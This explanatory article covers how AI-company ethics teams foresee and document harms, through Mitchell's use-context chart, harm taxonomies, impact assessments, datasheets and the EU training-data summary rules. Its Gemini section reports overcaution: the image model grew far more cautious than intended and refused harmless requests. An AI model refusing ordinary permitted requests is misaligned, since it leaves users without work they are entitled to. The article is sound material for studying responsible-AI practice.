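# How AI companies' ethics teams anticipate harm: datasheets, model cards, red-teaming and release review

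## What harm-focused ethics work in AI companies is

Many AI companies employ people to work out how a system could hurt someone, preferably before anyone outside the company uses it. They examine the data used to build the system and consider who it will affect, write down what they find, and try to make the system misbehave. They then take the results to the colleagues who want to release it.

This work has no settled name. Companies put it under responsible AI, AI governance or trust and safety. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at large technology firms. They called the people who do this work "ethics owners", because companies say that someone "owns" a project when they are responsible for seeing it through across departments. "Ethics team" is a plainer term that covers all of them. In 2019 these teams had no established practice to copy and no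 clear regulation to support them, unlike colleagues who "owned" legal affairs or security. That has partly changed. The European Union has begun to enforce its AI Act, and Microsoft has analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws to keep its internal rules in line with them, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*.

### How the work began inside companies

One of the best-known starting points for this work is a set of computer-generated captions that praised photographs of a disaster. In the mid-2010s, the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell worked at Microsoft on software that described photographs in sentences, research that fed into an app for blind people. In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) recalled giving the system a series of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr in 2015. They showed the Buncefield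 fire of December 2005, an explosion at an English oil storage terminal that injured 43 people. The system commented on how great the scene looked, with phrases that included "This is awesome" and "this is a great view", as she remembered in Muller's interview with her, *Machine Learning Experts*.

The cause was the training data. People photograph sunsets and fireworks far more often than disasters, so the model had learned to associate bright colours in the sky with words of pleasure. At about this time, Mitchell also noticed that the captions described white people as "people" and black people as "black people". She lost interest in raising benchmark scores and turned to how developers choose and examine their data. The story is one researcher's recollection, told years later, and the captions hurt nobody. It is still a fair example of the work, because she found the fault in the laboratory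 by testing the model on pictures unlike most of its training data.

Mitchell moved to Google in 2016. According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, she found scattered working groups of employees who already cared about the subject, and in 2017 two colleagues asked her to become their manager, which made them a team. She called it Ethical AI, and Timnit Gebru, known for research on how facial recognition products handle darker skin, joined as co-lead in September 2018. Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the team. In her testimony, Mitchell thanks Google executives for their support, while Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, told Bloomberg that it existed "because Meg Mitchell pushed for it to be a team". After her and Gebru's contested departures from Google, Mitchell spoke of "retrofitting" ethics into companies that had developed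 without it, in an interview for Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan*.

Public embarrassment also did much to push companies into this work. Nearly everyone Metcalf and colleagues interviewed named outside pressure as a primary reason their role existed. The scandals of the period included the Cambridge Analytica affair, which involved the use of Facebook data in political campaigns, and racial bias in software that predicts whether a defendant will flee before trial. Google also faced pressure from its own employees. Thousands signed a petition in April 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and dozens resigned the next month, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

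That June Google published seven principles for its AI work. It promised to proceed where "the overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides", and it listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons. Weighing foreseeable risks requires someone to identify them, but Google did not name anyone to do this in the principles. It revised them in 2025.

Microsoft's Aether Committee, an internal advisory group of researchers, engineers and policy experts, helped write the six principles that the company adopted in 2018. Microsoft dates the committee's launch to 2017, but according to *Aether Committee* on Eric Horvitz's website, Horvitz and the company's president, Brad Smith, founded it in 2016. In 2019, Microsoft set up an Office of Responsible AI and introduced the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that product staff must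 follow.

### The basic terms

Suppose a company makes a phone app that describes photographs aloud to blind people. The *product team*, including the manager who has promised the app for the autumn, builds it, sets its schedule and usually decides what ships. The *ethics team* is the staff whose job is to find and reduce the harms of the company's AI systems, such as a researcher who tests the app on pictures of road accidents.

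The *intended use* is the set of tasks, users and settings for which the company built and tested the app, in this case an adult using it to read a menu in a café. The company did not design it to read the dose on a medicine bottle, but people will try that within a week, and the app will sometimes get a figure wrong. An injury from a wrong dose is therefore a *foreseeable harm*, meaning an injury or loss to people that a competent team could have predicted before release from the system's data, uses and users. The harm still counts as foreseeable if the company's own team never thought of medicine bottles, so the oversight does not excuse them.

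*Affected people* are those on whom a system acts or whose data it contains, whether or not they use it. For the app, they include strangers in the background of a snapshot and families whose holiday albums were used as training data. They are easy to overlook because they are not customers. Gebru had such people in mind in 2020, when she wanted to examine a public dataset from Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. She wanted to know whether the technology detected pedestrians equally well whatever their skin tone, and how it handled people with wheelchairs or canes. According to Bloomberg, the group could go ahead only after months of meetings with Waymo and Google's lawyers. Waymo's spokeswoman said the company wanted any conclusions to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate".

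People dispute how much harm can be foreseen. Mitchell rejects the claim, which companies sometimes make, that nobody can predict what an AI system will do until the public tries it. She argues that a model trained on pictures of children can probably generate such pictures, and that the same goes for bomb instructions or discriminatory opinions. She concedes that researchers disagree about whether models also produce things with no counterpart in their data. Her argument therefore covers a large class of harms but leaves open whether harms with no counterpart in the data can be foreseen, and a team that relies on it has to know what its data contains.

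### Why these teams look for harm

The ethics team deliberately pays more attention to harms than to benefits. The product team already argues for the benefits, with a budget and a deadline behind it. Companies reward staff for launches, and as Mitchell told the senators, "You're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist," so hardly anyone outside the ethics team has a reason to raise the harms.

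Others in the industry describe the same thing. An ethics owner told Metcalf and colleagues that technology workers are rewarded for revenue, launches and clicks. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, one manager said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". The same manager was frightened by how much untracked AI was being released, but also thought it a disaster to block releases without telling people how to proceed. This evidence is staff testimony about their own workplaces rather than data on who got promoted, but people in different jobs, years apart, gave consistent accounts.

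Companies have some incentive to prevent harm, but it is weak. Another of the ethics owners interviewed in 2019 said that ethics never makes a company money but "can save you a lot of money". *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of half a decade of studies, found that pointing to long-term benefits was one of the main ways practitioners persuaded leadership to invest, and that teams took more interest once customers did. Many practitioners also warned that arguing from profit tends to produce superficial compliance. At Google, Mitchell instead tried to turn ethics work into something a team could itself launch. The model card, a short public document about a model's uses, test results and limits, began that way.

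### The harms that recur

An ethics team can sort most of what it finds into five kinds of harm. The sorting matters because the remedies differ.

*Unequal errors* occur when a system fails some groups more often than others. The standard example is Gebru's 2018 research, which found that some facial recognition products did poorly at categorising people with darker skin. A good average score can hide such a failure. In a profile by Google, Mitchell described her job as avoiding products that "consistently don't work well for some people and better for others".

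*Degrading or dangerous content* does harm through the output itself. When Microsoft developed MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, which generate pictures from written descriptions, it put explicit violence, nudity and threats to child safety first on its list of risks. *Privacy loss* can happen before a system produces any output. Critics of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, object that it trained its system on the public's faces without consent, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*.

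*Misuse by others* is awkward for engineers because the system may be working exactly as designed for someone who intends harm. In 2025, Microsoft's investigators helped police dismantle an international ring of fake technical-support callers who used AI to target older people. *Misplaced reliance* occurs when a user trusts an answer more than it deserves, even if nobody intends harm. Nearly one in five health-related conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, involve somebody assessing their own symptoms, though this figure measures exposure to bad advice, not the harm that results. In *Opening Thoughts of Margaret Mitchell*, a statement for a Democratic caucus in the US Congress, Mitchell (2023) identified medicine and law as the fields where believing a system's output can be a matter of life and death.

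Reducing one kind of harm may cause another. Training a system on more photographs of under-represented faces can narrow the gap in error rates between groups, but the company creates a privacy problem if it takes those photographs from the web without asking.

Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, add to the list of possible harms. An agent can pay the wrong invoice, for example, without producing insulting text or leaking data. Microsoft now has its staff look for separate dangers in agents, such as an agent gaining permissions it should not have or an attacker corrupting its stored memory. Teams reviewing these systems have to consider what the software can do as well as what it might output.

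### The order of work, and who does it

The work has six steps. Each step depends on the results of the one before, though few companies follow them as neatly as they appear in a table.

| Step | Question | Who normally does it |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee | Who will use the system or feel its effects, and how could it hurt them? | The product team, with methods and advice from the ethics team |
| Document | What went into the data and the model, and what are they fit for? | The engineers who built them, with policy and legal staff checking |
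| Test | Does the harm occur, how often, and to whom? | The product team for routine tests; specialist testers for high-risk systems |
| Weigh | Do the benefits justify the harms that remain? | The ethics and product teams together |
| Decide | Release, restrict, delay or drop? | Product leaders or a launch committee; top executives in the hardest cases |
| Check | Did the findings change the product, and did the changes hold? | Monitoring staff for the changes; the ethics team, if anyone, for the findings |

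Mitchell wants foresight research done before development begins, when a company can still decide not to build the system. Between testing and weighing there is usually a round of *mitigation*, meaning changes to reduce a harm, such as new training, a filter or a limit on access. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) places mitigation after testing and before the launch review. Developers may also go back to the data after a bad test result.

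At Microsoft, an employee planning a release answers a few factual questions about it, and software then assigns the requirements that apply. Product teams make their own assessments. A central red team tests new and high-impact technology by trying to make it behave harmfully. The Office of Responsible AI gets involved when foreseeable use or misuse could seriously injure someone, restrict human rights, or affect a person's legal status or chances in life. The office received more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026, alongside nearly 2,500 broader reviews of generative AI products and features.

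Higher-level bodies make the final release decisions. At Microsoft, the Senior Leadership Team decides on the most sensitive releases, according to a company training page. At Google, a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, approves new models. Products built on those models go through central risk reviews and their own forums.

These are the companies' own accounts of how the process should work. Staff lower down can find it harder to see what their part in it is. "There's no clear action item sometimes," a product manager said in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. The sixth step is the easiest to leave out, because by then the product has shipped and the next one is due. Without it, though, a company can't tell whether the other five were worth the effort. The figure of nearly 2,500 reviews in a year measures workload. It would be more useful to know how many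 of those products changed during review.

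## How to foresee harms before a system is built

Few developers think about harms unprompted while the design is still easy to change. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who build applications by writing instructions for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing these instructions, but none of the six without that expertise said so.

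### Mitchell's foresight chart

Mitchell teaches foresight with a chart, included in her Senate testimony, that pairs groups of people with contexts of use. The four columns are intended users, unintended users, intended affected people and unintended affected people. The three rows are the contexts: intended, unintended and out of scope. Mitchell treats the chart mainly as a two-by-four grid, because the system won't work for anyone in an out-of-scope context.

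The app that describes photographs aloud to blind people is intended for blind adults. Mitchell counts both malicious actors and people the developers forgot as unintended users. For this app, a malicious user could be a man who photographs strangers to learn what their name badges say, and a forgotten user could be a blind child. The people affected also include intended cases, such as a friend whose expression the user asks about, and unintended ones, such as a stranger in the background.

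The next step is to sort the contexts of use into intended, unintended and out of scope. Reading a café menu is an intended context. Reading the medicine bottle is an unintended one, because nobody developed the system for it and the results are unpredictable. A context is out of scope if the system cannot do the job at all, as when a user photographs a carton to find out whether the milk has gone off. The medicine bottle is more dangerous than the milk carton because the app will usually read the dose correctly, and the user will come to trust it.

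To fill a cell, the team writes down who is involved in that context and how the system could help or harm them. Mitchell labels the intended contexts "beneficial technology" and the unintended ones "problematic technology". In an article for Time about Google's Gemini, she warned that AI will not always be beneficial in intended contexts, and that unintended ones can bring useful surprises.

A team should act on each filled cell. For an intended context, it should run a test, using the cell to decide whom to test and what to measure. In Mitchell's example of cancer detection, developers who want to reduce the damage that wrong results do to women should report results by gender, and they may prefer to measure recall (the share of real cancers that the system finds) over precision (the share of its alarms that are right).

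In an unintended context, the team has to choose between training and testing the app on medicine labels, which would make them an intended use, and having the app decline to read doses. For an out-of-scope use, the team should at least tell users plainly that the app can't help.

Sometimes no design is acceptable, and the team should stop. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking whether a model could hurt people both when it fails and when it succeeds. Its example is a model that Stanford researchers trained to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. A wrong label can do harm, and so can a correct one if it leads a family to throw a teenager out. Better accuracy would not remove the harm from correct labels, so the team should raise it before anyone collects the data.

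### The Gemini image generator

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Users soon found it hard to get pictures of white people, and they shared images of racially diverse Nazis. Google paused the feature within about three weeks (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the product so that someone who asked for football players, or a person walking a dog, would see a range of people. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as pictures of a particular historical setting or of "a white veterinarian with a dog". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

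Mitchell argued in Time that things go wrong when an organisation treats all uses as the same or doesn't model uses at all. A picture generator has to distinguish requests for historical images from requests for diverse ones, and ambiguous requests from malicious ones. She filled in her chart with a few Gemini examples, and the entries below are similar illustrations.

| People | Intended context | Unintended context |
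|---|---|---|
| Intended users | A designer wants a crowd of football fans: show a range of people. A teacher wants soldiers of a given army and year: match the period. | A student takes a generated picture for a historical photograph. |
| Unintended users | A child wants a picture for a birthday card. | Someone wants racist propaganda, or a sexual image of a celebrity. |
| Intended affected people | Groups who appear in the pictures, and whom the system should neither leave out nor caricature. | People who see a generated picture that somebody passes off as real. |
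| Unintended affected people | Photographers and their subjects, whose pictures are in the training data. | A private person whose likeness turns up in an insulting scene. |
| Anyone, out of scope | Evidence of what happened in a breaking news event: the system can't supply it. | The same. |

The designer and the teacher are in the same cell but need opposite things. A team that writes down both needs can see that a single rule about diversity won't serve both people.

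Mitchell gave Google credit for part of the work. Its developers seem to have foreseen and corrected for the system's tendency to over-represent white people in neutral or positive scenes. She thought they caught this because a pro-white bias would obviously be a public relations disaster, whereas context of use was subtler. She guessed that the people best at foreseeing uses had too little power. Google had fired her, so she was not a neutral observer, but Raghavan's account agrees with hers on the main point.

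The chart suits the other fault less well. A team could have listed harmless requests that the product should answer, but it would have needed repeated testing to notice a model growing more cautious over time. Mitchell also had the advantage of filling in the chart after the event, when everyone knew which entry mattered.

### Other tools, and when to use them

The chart is quick to use and suits a team at the very beginning. But its cells start out blank, so the result depends on what the people filling it in can think of.

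A *harm taxonomy*, a sorted list of known harms, helps with that. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, drew theirs from 172 articles and frameworks. It has five branches:

- *Representational harms* stereotype, demean or erase a social group. One example is an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returns disproportionately many pictures of Black women.
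- *Allocative harms* deprive people of jobs, housing, credit or care.
- *Quality-of-service harms* are unequal errors between groups.
- *Interpersonal harms* damage relations between people, for instance through harassment or loss of privacy.
- *Social system harms* spread through society, as misinformation and environmental damage do.

A team that thinks only about bad outputs will easily miss the second and the last. The taxonomy is most useful for checking a list the team has already made. Shelby and colleagues warn that it can make practitioners less likely to imagine harms it leaves out. They worked mainly from academic literature with a Eurocentric outlook and did not cover what community campaigners have documented.

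A written *impact assessment* is preferable when someone will have to answer for the analysis later or when the law requires one. It covers much the same ground as Mitchell's chart but also records names and dates. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), a product team describes each intended use and lists its stakeholders, with the possible benefits and harms to each. Other fields cover unsupported uses, predictable failures and misuse, including whether misuse would affect marginalised groups differently. The team then collects all the harms in one table and adds an initial idea for mitigating each. Reviewers sign the assessment before development begins, and the team revisits it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

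Even the routine fields can be informative. The released file *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard v2* contains a completed copy for GovGPT, a New Zealand government chatbot. Under languages, it lists spoken output in English, with fluent spoken Māori as a possible future addition. A reviewer can see from this that people who want spoken Māori would get poorer service at launch.

The drawback is labour, since the team repeats eight sets of questions for every intended use. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) reports that developers often have trouble even starting such assessments.

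Microsoft has since moved part of this work into central systems. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a step called "Map", where staff establish what the technology is and which capabilities or uses need closer scrutiny. They draw on a shared catalogue of dozens of risks. For agents, they also use *threat modelling*, in which engineers trace how an attack or a fault could travel through the system.

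One of the company's examples is Copilot Health, a service that answers questions using people's own health records. The product team foresaw that users would leave out important details. Somebody with a sore calf might not mention a recent long-haul flight, even though the flight would change the advice. So the team designed the service to ask follow-up questions.

*Workshops with affected people* are worthwhile when those people know something the team cannot look up. Microsoft has held workshops with teenagers on AI companions and has designed technology with communities in East Africa and South Asia. Empathy mapping is an easier substitute. Team members choose a person the system would affect and write down what that person sees, hears, thinks and feels. Because this relies on the team's guesses, it works best as preparation for meeting such people. *ECHO* (2025) generates short fictional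 scenes in which a person encounters a biased system, then collects judgments of the harm from people and language models.

*Language models that suggest harms* are the fastest option. They suit a developer working alone on an early prototype, or a group that has run out of ideas. *RiskLens* (2026) describes an early example, AHA!, which generates examples of harm for each type of stakeholder in a planned system, and ExploreGen, which suggests possible uses and sorts them by the risk levels of the EU's AI Act. Farsight works inside the window where a developer writes instructions for a model. It shows news reports of related incidents and an editable diagram of possible uses, affected people and harms.

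The newer tools are meant to fix particular weaknesses. RiskLens itself searches past incidents for those relevant to a new product. The "sticky stories" in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) are for developers with no special interest in responsible AI (RAI). That is a sensible audience, because people who volunteer to test an ethics tool probably care about ethics already.

### How well the tools work

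Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 people who build applications with language models. Each participant first listed harms an email summariser might cause. They then used one of three tools to examine a program that detects toxic text, and finally listed harms for an article summariser without help. The 14 people who used Farsight named 2.42 more harms on average than at the start, and the 14 who used a simpler version named 3.00 more. The remaining 14 used a document that combined an older Microsoft guide with Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. Their average fell by 0.14, and the researchers suspect the document tired some of them.

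The participants had learned to list more harms, but it is much less clear whether they had become better at spotting the important ones. Seven raters, four of whom had co-written the paper, scored the harms without knowing which tool had produced them, and the average scores for likelihood and severity did not change significantly. The raters also barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

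Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) studied teams in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. In ten workshops, 54 participants considered a chatbot companion and a system for allocating donor kidneys, some with an AI assistant and some without. For the chatbot, the assisted teams produced 48% more benefits, risks and mitigations in total, and outside raters scored them higher on six of eight measures. Most of the extra items were not risks. The assisted teams listed 96 risks, compared with 80 for the unassisted teams, and 68 benefits, compared with 29.

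With the kidney system, the number of risks rose only from 42 to 46. The raters found those risks more specific to the system and the mitigations more effective, but saw little other improvement. Govers and colleagues noticed that the risks people identified themselves were more systemic and longer-term, whereas the assistant's were mostly faults in the model.

After assessing the chatbot with AI help, participants felt less anxious about it and were more comfortable recommending it to friends and family. The researchers count this as an improvement, but in an exercise meant to find harm, it could just as well be false comfort. One participant said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said". Several wanted to work out their own ideas before consulting the assistant, and teams would do well to do the same.

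Impact assessment forms have had less testing. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, teams completed one of three well-known forms for an imaginary video chatbot, which was either general-purpose or designed to screen job candidates. The researchers concluded only that such forms could help people imagine and reduce harms, and they did not test the forms on real products.

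Neither Wang and colleagues nor Govers and colleagues compared the harms people predicted with harms that later occurred, and no study appears to have done so. A researcher could compare the lists that teams made before release with complaints and incident reports from the following two years. The results would be hard to interpret, though, because if a company acts on a prediction and prevents the harm, the prediction looks like a false alarm.

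### How the step goes wrong

The list can grow too long to use. Wang and colleagues' 42 participants came up with 989 harms for four small features, and no product manager will work through hundreds of entries. Experienced raters disagreed so much about severity that ranking the harms by it would mean little. In the same study, participants who used Farsight had to keep only the harms that they agreed with and would report to colleagues and managers, which is a better filter than severity. A team can shorten the list further by dropping any harm that would not change the design, a test or the terms of release.

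A team may also resemble its intended users too closely. People foresee what could happen to people like themselves, or to their employer. One participant in the Farsight study realised they had begun by thinking about "protecting the AI company". Under Microsoft's template, reviewers confirm that team members with different expertise contributed, such as engineers, designers and data scientists, but a team can meet that condition without speaking to anybody the system will affect. For Copilot Health, Microsoft also carried out research with users from different socio-economic backgrounds, then limited the first release to adults in the United States, who matched the people it had studied.

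Developers often name no intended uses for a system because they consider it "general purpose." Mitchell calls the term a myth. She argues that developers train these systems on data that represents many tasks, and that those who call the result general are not specifying which ones. Developers are partly right, because language models can do many things and people keep discovering more. But a company can learn a lot about an open-ended product by looking at how people use it. Microsoft, for example, knows that people ask its consumer products more than 50 million health questions a day. A team that cannot list every use can still name the most common and most dangerous ones, and treat the rest as unintended until somebody has examined them.

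Other harms appear only when a system is widely used. A candidate wrongly rejected by one employer's biased screening program loses a chance at one job, but if most employers buy the same program, that candidate may not find work at all, even though the error rate is no higher. Teams can miss such harms because they tend to assess each product in isolation.

The Futures Wheel, one of the methods in Govers and colleagues' workshops, corrects for this. Participants write in the centre of a page that the use has become mainstream, then ask what would happen next. They add a consequence only if everyone finds it plausible, and ask the same question about each one until they have three rings of consequences. People should probably do this part themselves, because the assistant tends to dwell on faults in the model.

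### Whether anyone can predict what AI will do

The objection to trying to foresee harms is that nobody knows how an AI system will behave until the public has used it. Raghavan made a milder form of this argument after the Gemini affair, when he wrote that he could not promise the product would never generate offensive or inaccurate results, only that Google would act whenever it identified a problem.

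Mitchell replies that the training data shows what a model could produce. She wants researchers to test this connection by changing the data under controlled conditions, recording how the model's behaviour changes, and repeating the experiment as they make the model larger. Engineers already run small experiments of this kind, called ablation studies, but she says the field has almost forgotten them in its pursuit of more data.

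Mitchell also doubts many reports of "emergent" abilities, those with no counterpart in the training data. Google once said that its PaLM model could translate between Bengali and English without having seen matching sentences in the two languages. She was sceptical of this claim because developers seldom know their training data well enough to say what is missing from it.

That ignorance also weakens her reply. She accepts that there is no standard practice for measuring training data and no mature science of how it shapes a model's behaviour. For now, her reply helps predict what kinds of harm a model could do, but is little help in predicting how often they will happen or what will trigger them.

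Developers can predict a kind of harm and still need testing to find the particular ways a system causes it. When Microsoft was developing its image generator MAI-Image-1, child safety was already on the developers' list of risks. In a focused review during testing, they found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, even though the user had not mentioned children.

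Google could have foreseen Gemini's pictures of racially diverse Nazis by listing how people would use the product. Anyone who had written "historical pictures" in the chart could have tried a few such requests before launch and checked the results. An inventory of the training data would not have revealed the problem, because the fault lay in tuning that Google had added.

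## How to document the data with a datasheet

Mitchell argues that training data shows what a model could produce, but this helps only a team that knows what its data contains. Teams usually record what they know about their data in a *datasheet*, a document that answers a fixed set of questions about how people made a dataset and what others should use it for. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first posted in March 2018, when machine learning had no standard way of documenting data.

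The idea of a datasheet comes from electronics, where every component has a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. An engineer choosing a capacitor needs the sheet because a seemingly trivial quirk in one part can disrupt a whole circuit. Similarly, a gap in a set of training photographs can lead to a product that fails some of its users.

Electronics manufacturers test their components according to international standards and report the results in a datasheet. Datasets had no such standards. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, so readers have to trust whoever filled it in.

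### The seven groups of questions

The January 2020 revision of "Datasheets for Datasets", by Gebru and colleagues, has more than 50 questions in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset.

| Group | What it asks | A harm that an honest answer could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did you make the dataset, and who paid for it? | People gave their pictures for medical research, but the funder sells surveillance software. |
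| Composition | What does it contain, which groups appear in it, and could someone identify them? | It has few pictures of darker-skinned women, so a model will probably make more errors on them. |
| Collection | How did you get the data? Did the people in it know and agree? How much did you pay the workers? | Strangers' holiday pictures are in the dataset without their consent. |
| Preprocessing and labelling | What did you remove, change or label, and did you keep the originals? | A filter for offensive words deleted most posts in one dialect, so a model will handle that dialect badly. |
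| Uses | What have people used it for, and what should nobody use it for? | A hospital is about to diagnose patients with a model trained on data too thin for the purpose. |
| Distribution | Who can obtain it, and under what licence or restrictions? | Anyone can download names and faces, including a stalker. |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, deletes records and tells users about changes? | A person's record stays in circulation after they have asked for its removal. |

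Gebru and colleagues tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to avoid answering an early section on legal and ethical considerations, so the researchers moved its questions into the other sections. They also reworded questions that could be answered with a yes or no. On the advice of outside lawyers, they replaced questions about compliance with questions of fact, because an engineer can report whether people consented without judging whether the law required it.

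### An example: face photographs from the web

Suppose the team behind the photo-describing app wants it to tell blind users whether two pictures show the same friend. Researchers released a dataset for this task, Labeled Faces in the Wild, in 2007. It contains 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, which a program collected from online news articles. Gebru and colleagues wrote a datasheet for it to show how the questions work.

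The composition answers give the team reason to expect more errors for some groups than for others. About 77.5% of the people in the dataset are male and 83.5% are white, and only 1.57% are aged 20 or under. The app may well recognise a user's middle-aged male colleague more reliably than her teenage daughter, so the team should test it on teenagers before promising anything.

According to the datasheet's preprocessing section, software found the faces in the news pictures. That software may have missed some groups more than others. It also left few side views, and the dataset has few pictures in very poor light. This matters for the app because a blind user can't frame a shot as a press photographer does.

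The answers about collection concern privacy. Nobody asked the people in the pictures for consent, on the grounds that the pictures were already public. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), a critique of large image datasets, describes "in the wild" as often a euphemism for "without consent". That phrase is part of this dataset's name. In the section on uses, Gebru and colleagues rule out high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement.

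Some of the answers are poor, and a reviewer should send them back. One question is about sensitive data, such as racial origin and biometric data. The answer given is that the dataset contains nothing confidential, since everything came from news stories. But public information can still be sensitive, and a face with a name attached is what someone needs to train a system to recognise that person. The same mistake appears in the answer on future harms, where the risk is described as minimal because the data was already public.

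### Choices in writing one

Gebru and colleagues recommend reading every question before collecting any data, then answering each group of questions at the relevant stage. A team that has no good answer about consent can then still change its plan. If the team waits, some answers may be lost. The writers of the faces datasheet started more than a decade after the dataset's release. They could only put "Unknown" when asked whether anyone had carried out an ethical review or studied the effects on the people pictured, even though they had chosen this dataset largely because its creators had documented it so well. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) explain that nobody can work out such facts by examining the finished system.

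A datasheet can use fixed fields or free text. Fixed fields are quick to fill in and easy to compare, and software can complete some of them. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the process because they want the writer to stop and think. A sensible compromise is to use fixed fields for counts, dates and licences, and free text for known faults and unsuitable uses.

Outsiders can check a public datasheet, and people can learn from it that their data is in use, but it can also reveal trade secrets or expose the company to legal claims. A team that expects to publish may leave out the most awkward facts, so it should first write a full version for internal reviewers, including the ethics team, and then decide what to remove from the public one.

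Two related formats suit narrower needs. Bender and Friedman proposed *data statements* in 2018 for language datasets. These concentrate on the people who produced the data, including those who labelled it. A labeller's native language, for instance, can affect which remarks they mark as rude. Google's *data cards* are shorter, structured summaries for readers who need the main facts quickly. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets* (2023) treats the original datasheet questions as a general starting point and adds others for speech recordings.

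### Whether datasheets help

In the most direct test of datasheets, Boyd (2021) asked 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud while they worked on a problem using a dataset with deliberate ethical faults. The 11 who had a datasheet consulted it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the 12 who had none. This is encouraging, but the group was small, and noticing a problem in an exercise is easier than delaying a real product because of it.

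Writing a datasheet may help the writer less than reading one helped Boyd's engineers. Heger and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 practitioners at a single large technology company and had them answer questions from Gebru and colleagues' list. The practitioners did not see what the questions had to do with responsible AI, and they struggled to judge what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know. They also wanted as much automation as possible, which would save time but remove the reflection that Gebru and colleagues hoped for. Heger and colleagues recommend more explicit prompts about how features of a dataset can lead to harm.

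In practice, many people leave parts of the documentation blank. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) analysed all 7,433 dataset cards, which are description pages with suggested sections, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Every section was filled in on 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or popular datasets may have more diligent owners.

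Dataset owners usually describe the format of their data but skip its origins and risks, which are the parts an ethics team most needs. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 dataset cards. It found at least partial content in 68% of the sections describing the dataset, but in only 17% of those on how it was created and 9% of those on considerations for its use.

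Later work has explained these gaps more than it has closed them. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed frameworks for documenting AI, only eight of which came with any evidence from use in practice. Across 22 studies with such evidence, they found that staff had too little time and reward for documentation, and that the forms fitted badly with their daily work. Another form is unlikely to fix these problems. A company could instead require a complete datasheet before engineers can train on a dataset.

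### Why the largest models have the weakest documentation

A few thousand face pictures are easy to describe. But *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) points out that the collections behind the largest models are often far too large to check by hand. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text and more than a billion images. When a company takes data from the web, it usually can't identify the people in the data or ask for their consent.

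A dataset's size only partly excuses a developer from documenting it. A developer that cannot describe every page can still list its sources, explain its filters and inspect a random sample. A product team that builds on another company's model can write datasheets for the data it adds and for its test sets, which are much smaller than the model's original training data.

Secrecy is harder to overcome. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called training data one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. A detailed list of sources could help competitors and people with a reason to sue. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that Anthropic had taken users' comments to train Claude models.

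A case in the EU's Court of Justice shows that a developer can benefit from not disclosing its training data. The press publisher Like Company sued Google in Hungary over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice about the training of the models, among other things. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the Court, called the training questions hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. A list of the websites Google used for training might have settled whether it had.

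### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training and applies to open models too. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the requirement on 2 August 2026.

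The template is narrower than a datasheet. Its main purpose is to help people exercise legal rights, especially copyright and data protection. It has no questions about whether people consented or which uses to avoid. Developers must describe the demographic characteristics of the content they crawled, but for the training data as a whole they only have to do so where the information is readily available. To protect trade secrets, the Commission also limited how much detail it requires.

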